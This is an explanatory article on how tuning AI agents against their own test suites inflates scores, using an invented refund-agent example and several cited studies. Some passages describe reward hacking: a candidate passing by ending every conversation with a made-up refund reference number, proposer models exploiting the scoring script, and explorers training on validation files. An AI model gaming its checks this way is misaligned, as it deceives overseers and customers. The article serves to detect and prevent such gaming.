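# Keeping an agent from overfitting its own evaluation suite: search budgets, stopping rules, reserved scenarios and the record of the search

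## What goes wrong when an agent is tuned on the tests that grade it

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with the software that lets it act over several steps. It might look up an order, query a database or write to a customer, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model form its harness, sometimes called a scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) divides the ways of improving an agent into changes to the model's parameters and changes to the harness, and describes harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse.

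Developers judge such changes by running the agent on an evaluation suite, a set of test situations called scenarios, each with a rule for scoring what the agent does. They keep changes that raise the score and discard those that lower it. After a few dozen rounds, the suite has shaped the agent as well as graded it. The final version may then do better on the suite than on the wider range of tasks the suite is meant to represent, which statisticians call overfitting. Developers cannot tell how large this effect is from the suite score alone, because overfitting inflates that score.

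### The tuning loop

The incumbent is the version of the agent that the developer currently keeps. In each round, a proposer (an engineer, a separate language model or the agent itself) writes one or more changed versions, called candidates. The developer runs the candidates and the incumbent on the same scenarios, then applies an acceptance rule to decide whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The next round starts from the version that was kept. Hu and Tang (2026) write in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that prompt optimisers, agents that revise their own tools and memories, and model-guided searches over computer programs all share this step.

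Their notation makes the comparison exact. Let r be 1 when a version passes a scenario and 0 when it fails. Over n scenarios,

measured gain = (1/n) × Σ [r(candidate, scenario i) − r(incumbent, scenario i)].

Scenarios that both versions pass, or both fail, don't affect the difference between their scores. If, out of 100 scenarios, the candidate passes nine that the incumbent fails and fails five that the incumbent passes, the measured gain is four percentage points, and it comes from only fourteen scenarios.

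Most systems use the simplest acceptance rule, greedy acceptance, which keeps a candidate if its measured gain is above zero. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that nearly all research has focused on better ways to propose candidates and has left this rule largely unexamined. Greedy acceptance typically fails through false promotion, in which a candidate replaces the incumbent although it is no better on the wider range of tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, add a threshold to the definition so that a developer can also count a promotion as false if its true gain is too small to matter.

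### Development set, selection set and holdout

A scenario can be used to find ideas for the proposer, to choose among candidates, or to let an outsider judge the result, but it works poorly for judging the result once it has been used for either of the other purposes. Developers therefore split the suite into three sets. The proposer may read the agent's failures on the development set. The acceptance rule uses scores on the selection set to decide which candidate to keep. The holdout consists of scenarios and seeds that the developer reserves before the search and does not use to steer it. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run or in a generated scenario. Usage varies in the literature, and Shawn applies "held-out" to the small set on which the loop selects.

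Hu and Tang define two measures of the damage. A version's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its true score, which the holdout score estimates. Overstatement is the gain measured on the selection set minus the true or held-out gain. Suppose the starting version scores 71% on the selection set and 70% on the holdout, and the final version scores 80% and 74%. The final version's inflation is six points. The gain is nine points on the selection set and four on the holdout, so the overstatement is five points, which equals the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

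In an invented example, a retailer has an agent that handles refund requests and a suite of 400 stress-test scenarios in which customers misstate purchase dates, attach forged receipts or claim the same refund twice. The scenarios come in 40 families of ten, and those in a family share a template or test the same weakness, such as the double claim. The agent passes 280 of the 400, or 70%. Before anyone reads the individual failures, the developer reserves 20 whole families and divides the other 200 scenarios in half. The plan allows 20 candidates.

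| Set (invented figures) | Scenarios | What the proposer sees | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 100 | Transcripts and failures | Ideas for new candidates |
| Selection set | 100 | Scores, or only the decision to accept or reject | Choosing between candidate and incumbent |
| Holdout | 200, in 20 families | Nothing during the search | Measuring the result |

### How chance gets into the winning score

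Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to selection within a round, repeated testing across rounds, and the dependence of later candidates on earlier results. All three are problems because a score on 100 scenarios is a noisy estimate. For an agent with a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points if the scenarios are treated as independent.

The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because selection favours candidates that were lucky. If four candidates all have a true pass rate of 70%, with independent errors, the highest score will average 1.03 standard errors above the truth, or about 75%. With sixteen such candidates, it will average 1.77 standard errors above, or about 78%, even though the winner is no better than the rest. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse.

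Real candidates differ somewhat in quality, and because they are rewrites of one agent that face the same scenarios, they also share part of their error. Hu and Tang allow for both. In their model, on a fresh selection set, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the spread of the measured gains within the round, h² is the share of that spread (as variance) that reflects real differences, and κ is the multiplier from the last paragraph, 1.03 for four candidates. Take a true spread of three points and a chance spread of four. The measured spread is then five points, because variances add (9 + 16 = 25), and h² is 9/25, or 0.36. The winner will lead the round's average by about 5.2 points, of which 1.9 are real and 3.3 are luck.

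Repeated testing can let worthless changes through even when each round has only one candidate. Suppose that none of 20 candidates improves on the incumbent, and that the developer uses a strict test that accepts a worthless change only 5% of the time. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Greedy acceptance is far laxer, since on fresh scenarios a change with no true effect beats the incumbent almost half the time, ignoring ties. Shawn compares the loop to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever reaches significance.

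The losses can also accumulate unnoticed, because the log records every accepted change as a gain, even a harmful one. Hu and Tang work out the case in which every proposed change does the same small harm and each round uses fresh scenarios. If each change makes the agent one point worse, and noise leads the greedy rule to accept a change in 30% of rounds, the agent loses an average of 0.3 points a round, or six points over 20 rounds.

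Writing new candidates in response to earlier scores on the same scenarios is harder to correct for. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. An analyst has a sample with, say, twenty attributes, all pure noise with a true average of zero. She checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, then builds an index that adds up the attributes, each multiplied by the sign she saw. The index's true average is also zero, but the paper's formula implies that its expected value in her sample is √(2d/π) standard errors for d attributes, or about 3.6 for twenty. Correcting for all 21 looks at the data (the twenty attributes and the index) by dividing the usual 5% error rate by 21 would raise the threshold to about 2.8 standard errors, and the index would usually exceed that too.

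The correction fails because it counts tests and assumes that each hypothesis existed before the data did. A proposer who tries small edits one at a time, notes which ones raised the selection score, and combines those into the next candidate does much the same as the analyst did. Sun and colleagues point out that selection within a round and repeated testing would distort results even with fresh scenarios every time. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons can deal with both. Adaptive rewriting causes a different problem because it reuses scenarios, which makes the candidate depend on the same scenarios that grade it.

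Dwork and colleagues give the textbook remedy, which is to use fresh data for every procedure that depends on earlier results, and explain why few people follow it. If the refund agent's 100 selection scenarios were split among 20 candidates, each candidate would get only five. Developers therefore have little choice but to reuse the selection set, and they need a way to limit the overfitting that reuse can cause.

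### When the score is real and the test is wrong

The problems described so far come from luck, which does not repeat on new scenarios. An exploit, which is behaviour that earns score through a flaw in the test and not by doing the task, does repeat. Suppose the scoring script for the refund scenarios checks only that the agent's last message contains a refund reference number. A candidate that closes every conversation with a made-up number will pass. It will pass again under new seeds, on a selection set ten times the size, and on the holdout if the same script grades it. A statistical test would correctly show that this candidate scores higher than the incumbent. To find the flaw, someone has to read transcripts or check the scoring script, and the search needs a rule that halts it when they find one.

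### Which kind of Goodhart's law each safeguard addresses

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper uses G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it. For the refund agent, G is the quality of its work on real requests and M is its score on the selection set.

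In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. The chance errors described above all belong here. Adaptive rewriting arguably does too, since it selects for the difference between the score and the skill. A larger selection set reduces the noise, a cap on the number of candidates limits the search's chances to benefit from it, and a stricter acceptance rule rejects small, lucky leads. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest form to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes", that is, to shrink a surprising score towards what they had reason to expect beforehand. The two views are compatible because shrinking corrects the estimate, but the winner will still tend to be a version that had more luck than its rivals.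 A developer who wants to report the winner's quality still needs scores that played no part in choosing it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. The suite score may track real quality quite well among lightly tuned refund agents, but a heavily tuned agent may have a special routine for each family in the selection set and be no better at handling refunds in general. New scenarios from the same families would not show this, so the developer in the refund example reserved whole families. The search budget also helps by limiting how far the search can move from ordinary agents.

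Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on something that was correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are long, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. The extreme form is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes the grades. The invented reference number is an example of metric manipulation. Adding scenarios does not prevent it. The relevant safeguards are inspecting the scoring rule and having a stopping rule based on what the inspection finds.

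Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that knows the metric and exploits it for its own aims. In a tuning loop, that party could be the agent, or a proposer model that has worked out how the scoring script works. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts no such effects in its own experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies, but warns that later systems might be capable of them. Keeping the holdout and the scoring code out of the proposer's reach protects against this, as does stopping a run at signs of tampering. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four mechanisms often occur together, so one suspicious gain may call for several of these checks.

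### The order of the work

Most of these safeguards lose their force once someone has seen the scores, so the order in which they are set up matters. The refund developer first reserves the twenty families and the seeds for running them, because nobody can forget a failure that has already suggested an edit. The developer then sets a search budget, which limits how much the proposer may try and how often anyone may read the scores. Here the budget is 20 candidates, or at most 2,000 candidate runs if each candidate is run once on each selection scenario. Next, the developer writes down the acceptance rule, before having a favourite candidate that might influence it, and the stopping rules, which are conditions that end a single run or the whole search. Tuning begins only after all this is done. When the budget runs out or a stopping rule ends the search, the developer opens the holdout and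 scores the starting and final versions on it. The report gives both scores with their uncertainty, along with the search record, which contains the plan, a log of everything tried, including rejected candidates, and a log of every use of the holdout.

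## How much tuning inflates a score

If a developer scores 20 candidates that are no better than the incumbent on 100 scenarios and picks the highest scorer, that candidate will appear to beat the incumbent by about six points on average. This figure comes from Hu and Tang's winner's-curse formula in the previous section. Deriving the formula shows which facts about a suite a developer needs to calculate the figure for another search.

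### The best of K candidates

Suppose the proposer writes K candidates in one round, and the developer runs all of them and the incumbent on the same n selection scenarios. Hu and Tang split each candidate's measured gain into three parts:

measured gain of candidate k = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

Δₖ is candidate k's true gain over the incumbent. The error c is common to all K candidates, because they are tested on the same scenarios and compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent does unusually badly on this set, every candidate's gain looks larger than it is. The remaining error, ηₖ, is specific to candidate k. The model assumes that all three vary independently and follow normal distributions. The true gains have a standard deviation of s, and the individual errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e.

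Since c moves every candidate by the same amount, it has no influence on which one wins. That depends on Δₖ + ηₖ, which has a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²). The winner therefore leads the average of its round by σ × κ, where κ is the multiplier for the best of K draws, about 1.87 for twenty. The share h² = s²/σ² of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ + the mean of c.

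On scenarios that played no part in earlier decisions, c averages zero and the last term drops out.

A developer can estimate the noise from how often two versions disagree. If a candidate and the incumbent get different results on a share q of the scenarios, the measured gain has a variance of (q − Δ²)/n. For the refund agent, suppose all 20 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent and each disagrees with it on 20% of the 100 selection scenarios. The variance is then 0.20/100, or 0.002. If half of this variance is specific to each candidate, in line with the 44% to 60% that Hu and Tang measured in their own runs, e is √0.001, or 3.2 points. Because the candidates don't differ in quality, s and h² are zero, and the expected overstatement is 3.2 × 1.87, or about 5.9 points.

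The same invented assumptions give these expected overstatements, in points, for other sizes of search:

| Candidates in the round | 25 scenarios | 100 scenarios | 400 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

Quadrupling the number of scenarios halves the error, while quadrupling the number of candidates raises it by about 70%. The overstatement in a single search can also differ widely from the average. In the refund example, the shared error c also has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the overstatement has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points around its mean of 5.9.

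The formula describes the best-scoring candidate before anyone decides whether to keep it. When most proposals are harmful, the bias is larger among accepted candidates. A single candidate that makes the refund agent 4.5 points worse, which is one standard error of its measured gain, will still outscore the incumbent about 16% of the time. When it does, by Hu and Tang's calculation, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by 1.53 standard errors on average, or 6.8 points. The log would then record a gain of a little over two points for a change that made the agent 4.5 points worse.

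### Twenty rounds on the same scenarios

The formula assumes fresh scenarios, but most developers reuse theirs. Hu and Tang measured the effect of reuse in a study whose hypotheses and design they wrote down before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of 336 runs had ended. Small language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model saw the current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The failures came from a pool of 256 items separate from the selection set, so changing the selection set's size did not affect what the model could read. The held-out score came from another 600 items that the loop never used. Hu and Tang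 ran each setting eight times with different seeds.

With greedy acceptance, the final scores on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
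| 7B model, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

(1.5B and 7B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. All other figures are percentage points.)

The fall in inflation was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Hu and Tang's other predictions were less successful. They expected larger selection sets to produce better final instructions, which happened on TREC with both models but not on GSM8K. Based on a smaller earlier experiment, they also expected greedy loops with 16 items to damage performance on Banking77. Performance there fell by an average of only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight runs lost anything. The selection score on 16 items, meanwhile, rose by 12.5 points.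 Neither of two more cautious acceptance rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The size of the selection set therefore affected the score's inflation much more reliably than it affected the quality of the final instruction.

Hu and Tang also used these runs to check the formula, in an analysis they planned only afterwards. It covered 72 changes that the loops accepted in the first round, before the selection set had influenced any decision. With 16 items, the measured gains exceeded the held-out gains by an average of 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. The average excess was 3.2 points with 64 items, against a predicted 3.8, and 0.1 with 256, against a predicted 1.3. In individual settings the prediction was off by up to six points, so a figure like the refund agent's 5.9 is only a rough guide to the size of the error.

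With 16 items, later accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the formula implies. This is probably because part of the incumbent's score already came from luck on those same items, and a new candidate had to beat that lucky score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may protect the loop from some bad changes, but it may also keep out real improvements, and their data don't show which matters more. The errors still add up, because each accepted change increases the incumbent's inflation by exactly the amount its gain was overstated. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20.

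Most of these loops began with a one-sentence instruction that was easy to improve. The refund agent already passes 70% of its scenarios, so its situation is closer to another of Hu and Tang's experiments, which started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction produced by an earlier run. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of the eight runs per condition after seeing the first half, so the pooled figures are exploratory, but both halves show the same pattern.

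### Prompt optimisers

Developers often leave the tuning to existing tools, and Hu and Tang examined two of them, again with 600 held-out items. GEPA uses a language model to analyze an instruction's failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and searches among them using their scores on the validation set. Both tools therefore use the validation set as a selection set.

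After 2,250 scoring calls with 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores showed gains of 45.0 points on TREC and 22.5 on Banking77. The held-out gains were 18.5 and 3.7, so validation overstated them by 26.5 and 18.8 points. With 256 items, validation understated the gain on TREC by 1.9 points and overstated the gain on Banking77 by 3.7. When GEPA started from a strong instruction of its own, validation with 16 items showed a gain of 25.0 points on both tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. MIPROv2's gains with 16 items were overstated by 5.5 points on TREC and 6.6 on Banking77, where the instruction it returned was 1.6 points worse than the original. With 256 items, the overstatement fell to 0.7 and 2.4 points, though the difference on Banking77 was well within chance.

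These numbers describe the scores the tools use to select candidates, so they do not contradict GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets. A larger validation set did not always yield a better product. MIPROv2's held-out gain on TREC doubled with the larger set, but GEPA's did not grow, because scoring each candidate took sixteen times as many calls and GEPA could try far fewer. On average, it had built up 91 versions with 16 items and nine with 256. GEPA's score on the small set was badly wrong, but the resulting instruction was about as good as the one from the larger set.

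The formula tracked how the error changed with validation set size and search length, but did not predict the error's exact size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 items, the formula predicted 9.0 points, but the observed value was 5.5.

### Evolved harnesses on unseen tasks

Hu and Tang did not test agents that act over several steps. They note that such agents behave differently from one run to the next, which adds noise and, if that noise is specific to each candidate, enlarges the winner's curse. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whole harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of 89 command-line tasks. They used Agentic Harness Engineering, a published method in which a model studies records of earlier runs and edits the prompts, tools and memory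 around the agent. They criticized earlier studies for using the same tasks to guide the search and to compute the final score, so they used 45 tasks for the search, chose the best harness on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34.

On those 34 tasks the average gain was zero. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits encoded shortcuts for particular tasks and that the method is prone to severe overfitting.

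Their data are better evidence against a large gain than for severe overfitting. With 34 tasks and two runs per task, one attempt is worth about 1.5 points, so each of the two changes amounts to roughly one attempt. If the old and new harness disagreed on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the difference in a single run would be 7.7 points, and a real gain of several points could easily be missed. The apparent gain was also small when Wang and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. The evolved harness solved 69.7% at the first attempt, against 67.6% for the original. They suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little room for harness changes to help, since a basic prompt and a command-line tool are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. They found large gains on long-running games, but those gains are no evidence that a harness transfers, because a model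 revised the harness for each game and they scored it on that same game.

Other recent work on harness search has had mixed results. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports that a method called HarnessBank improved first-attempt success on held-out tasks in all seven benchmarks its developers tried. They selected the harness on training tasks only, kept the model (Qwen3.6-27B) fixed, and averaged three attempts per task. Wang and colleagues' zero therefore applies to one method on one benchmark, and harness tuning can produce gains that carry over to new tasks.

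*RRSI* (2026) names three ways a harness search can widen the gap between scores on the tasks it used and scores on new ones. The search may add benchmark-specific patterns to the harness, promote candidates that scored well because of noise, or add complexity that raises the score without improving how the agent works. The best-of-K formula accounts only for the noise, so the score of a refund agent with a separate routine for every scenario family in the selection set could be inflated by more than 5.9 points.

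### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

Older research on machine learning benchmarks gives reasons to worry less. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then ran a broad range of existing models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

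Recht and colleagues attribute those drops to slightly harder new images rather than to overfitting. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, gains on the old test sets should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old sets corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models kept almost exactly the same order. The old scores were greatly inflated, but the gains were not. The refund developer's reserved families may also be harder than the selection set, so a gap between the selection and holdout scores does not by itself show that tuning caused it. The developer can check by scoring the starting version on both sets.

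Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked for the same effect in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on the public part of the test set throughout the competition, but hides their scores on the private part, which decide the winner, until the end. In nearly all the competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely. Among the top 10% of submissions, where tuning to the public score should be strongest, any overfitting was typically below one percentage point. A statistical test found more large gaps between the two scores than chance would produce, especially among those top submissions, but with test sets this big, even a tiny systematic effect is detectable.

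Among the exceptions, one competition had a public test set of only 90 items. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In a third, the public and private parts were not random halves of the same data.

### Whether a strategy fits into a few words

Benchmark reuse may do little harm because successful strategies tend to be simple. A researcher who has looked at thousands of scores may end up with a recipe that fits on one line, which leaves little room for the peculiarities of a test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on AI agents that do machine learning research.

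In their experiment, an agent called the explorer repeatedly rewrote a training program and saw each new model's score on a validation set. Each time the explorer set a new best score, a second agent read its notes and condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent, the reproducer, received only that prompt and the training data, without the validation set or the explorer's program or notes. If the reproducer did as well as the explorer, the strategy could not have depended on much detail about the validation items.

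Across eight datasets, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the count was the same at both prompt lengths. Reproducers with an empty prompt scored only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on separate holdout data.

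Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorers overfit. They gave the explorers access to the validation data, told them to maximise the validation score above all else and, on several tasks, shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The validation score was now more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The reproducers, with prompts of up to 128 tokens, failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38. They also failed at six of the 64 checkpoints without such a gap, so the method detected every case of overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

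The theory behind the experiment is a matter of counting. If the final model depends on the validation set only through a message chosen from M possible messages, then with probability at least 1 − δ its validation error differs from its true error by no more than

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

M grows exponentially with the length of the message, so the guarantee depends on that length relative to the number of test items. The guarantee is also very loose. For 32 tokens from an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 and δ of 5%, it allows an error of about 6 points with 50,000 validation items and 20 points with 5,000. With the refund agent's 100 scenarios, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental results are much stronger than this theory can explain.

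Their test would also miss some exploits. The overfitted explorers had trained on validation data that the reproducers did not have, so their advantage could not carry over. But the refund agent's trick of closing every conversation with a made-up reference number can be described in a dozen words. A reproducer could follow that description and pass the same faulty script.

### What decides the size of the error

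The size of the test set explains much of the difference between these findings. The largest accuracy competition that Roelofs and colleagues studied had 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 items. Under the refund example's noise assumptions, the best-of-K formula gives an expected overstatement of about 0.3 points for that competition, compared with about 11 points for 1,000 submissions and 90 items. Hu and Tang's experiment supports this explanation, since they varied only the number of selection items and inflation fell from double figures to a few points as that number grew. The refund agent's 100 scenarios are in the range where they found a substantial error. The 4,000 brain recordings that came from only seven people suggest a further problem. If scenarios from one family tend to pass or fail together, 100 scenarios from 20 families contain less information than 100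 unrelated ones, and the estimate of 5.9 points is too low.

The overstatement also depends on how many versions the search tries and how much they differ. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier work which argues that the models people submit to benchmarks often make very similar predictions, and that this limits overfitting. In the formula, similar candidates share most of their error, so selecting the highest scorer benefits less from luck. If only a tenth of the noise variance in the refund example were specific to each candidate, instead of half, the expected overstatement would fall from 5.9 to 2.6 points. The results for GEPA and MIPROv2 fit this pattern. GEPA kept adding new versions and overstated its gains on 16 items by about 19 to 27 points, whereas MIPROv2 chose from a fixed pool of 16 instructions and overstated them by about 6. The two tools differ in other respects too, so the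 comparison is only suggestive. Keeping candidates short does not prevent overstatement when the test set is small. Hu and Tang asked for instructions of under 120 words, and the selection scores on 16 items were still 13 to 20 points too high.

Access to the test items can also produce a false score. When Bertran and colleagues' explorers could see only scores, they showed no sign of overfitting on validation sets of 5,000 items or more. Once the explorers could open the files, they trained on them, and every exploit they found depended on that access. The refund agent's proposer could do the equivalent by reading the selection scenarios and writing the expected decisions into the prompt. Hiding the items prevents this, but not the winner's curse, which can arise from scores alone. In Hu and Tang's main study, the proposer never saw a selection item.

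The evidence is thinnest on the proposer's instructions. In the ordinary runs, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide. In the overfitting runs, they told it that its sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy and that past agents had done very well. But every run with the aggressive wording also gave the explorer the validation files, so these results can't show how much the wording contributed. Someone developing a refund agent has good reason to ask the proposer for better handling of refunds instead of a higher score, but should still rely on file permissions to keep it away from the selection scenarios. *HarnessCompass* (2026) follows a similar principle in a coding benchmark, letting the search see only 50 of 500 tasks and keeping the other 450 to measure whether the result generalises.

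## Setting aside scenarios and seeds before the search begins

The final score's meaning depends on what the developer reserves. If the refund developer had reserved only new seeds, a good score on them would show that the agent did not depend on lucky runs, but not how well it handled unfamiliar kinds of fraud, because the search would already have used every scenario.

### Four kinds of holdout

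Holdouts range from new seeds, the weakest kind, to scenarios from outside the suite, the strongest.

| What the developer reserves | In the refund example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds of known scenarios | The same double claim, run again with other random choices | A score that depended on lucky runs |
| New scenarios in known families | A double claim with different goods, dates and wording | Answers memorised for particular scenarios |
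| Whole families | A kind of fraud that appears nowhere in the other sets | Special routines for the families in the selection set |
| Scenarios by other authors or from real use | Cases written by the retailer's fraud team, or past customer requests | Situations that the suite's authors did not think of |

A new family also brings new scenarios and new random choices, so a strong holdout will usually expose the weaker failures too. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) expect settings that fail on new seeds to fail on new problems as well. But a low score on a strong holdout does not show which failure caused it, so reserving seeds is worthwhile even when whole families are available. The refund developer can rerun the final version on the selection scenarios with new seeds. A lower score there suggests that luck in individual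 runs raised the original score. Any further fall on the reserved families comes from the scenarios, which may be unfamiliar to the agent or just harder.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the kind of holdout a developer needs depends on how general the agent should be. An agent for one task under stable conditions should be tested on fresh examples of that task. If conditions may change after release, the examples should come from changed conditions. An agent for every task in a domain, such as the web, should be tested on unseen tasks, and an agent for any domain should be tested on unseen domains. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the 17 agent benchmarks they reviewed lacked a suitable holdout, and they warn that developers can then take shortcuts without meaning to.

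Fraudsters invent new tricks, so the developer reserved whole families of scenarios to stand in for changed conditions. If fraud never changed, new scenarios in known families would be enough for the refund agent. A claim that the agent can handle customer service in general would need tests on unseen tasks, such as delivery complaints or warranty repairs, and not just on twenty unfamiliar kinds of refund fraud. Real requests come closest to what the retailer cares about, but someone has to work out the right decision for each one, and few of them will be frauds. A small sample of real requests is therefore more useful for checking the suite than for replacing it.

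### What happens on new seeds

The most direct evidence on seeds comes from tuning the settings of conventional algorithms. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned a solver for logic problems on a single problem, so that only the random seeds differed between tuning and testing. They scored each setting on 1, 10 or 100 seeds, then tested the chosen settings on 1,000 others. Tuning on one seed quickly produced the best score on that seed, but the gain did not carry over to the test seeds. Gains from tuning on 10 or 100 seeds took longer to find but carried over better. The best test results came from a method that used more seeds for the most promising settings.

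The effect can be much larger in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) used automatic tools to tune a learning algorithm on Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that must swing up in as few steps as possible. One tool, DEHB, tries many settings in short runs and gives longer runs to the best. Another tries settings at random. The scores below are roughly the number of steps the arm needed, up to a limit of 500, so lower is better.

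| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, test seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With five tuning seeds or fewer, the settings DEHB chose did more than four times worse on the test seeds than in tuning. Random search scored slightly worse than DEHB in tuning but far better on the test seeds, so anyone comparing the two tools by their tuning scores would have picked the wrong one. Using more tuning seeds did not fix DEHB's problem here. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring each setting on many seeds makes the search harder. Some of these averages are also very uncertain; DEHB's average of 341, for example, has a standard deviation of 183 across repetitions.

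The refund developer shouldn't expect a factor of four, because a seed in reinforcement learning affects a whole training run, in which small early differences can grow, whereas a prompt edit leaves the model unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt tuning for contract and code review, and reports that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case. But most of those suites had fewer than 20 cases, so one case was worth more than five percentage points.

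In a closer comparison, *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) had a language model write and revise control programs for six simulated tasks. During the search, Farmer scored every program on the same ten seeds, numbered 0 to 9. After the search finished, Farmer scored each generation's winner on seeds 1000 to 1099, which overlapped with neither the search seeds nor a block of seeds inspected in a pilot study. Farmer ran ten searches per task. In four of the six tasks, the last generation's winner beat the first generation's winner on the held-out seeds in all ten searches.

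Acrobot was the exception. Scores on the search seeds rose, but held-out scores fell in six of the ten searches. The median held-out change was −6.38, on scores of around −100, with a 95% interval from −18.64 to 7.98. The drop could mean that the search had specialised in its ten seeds, but the interval includes zero, so Farmer does not claim a systematic decline.

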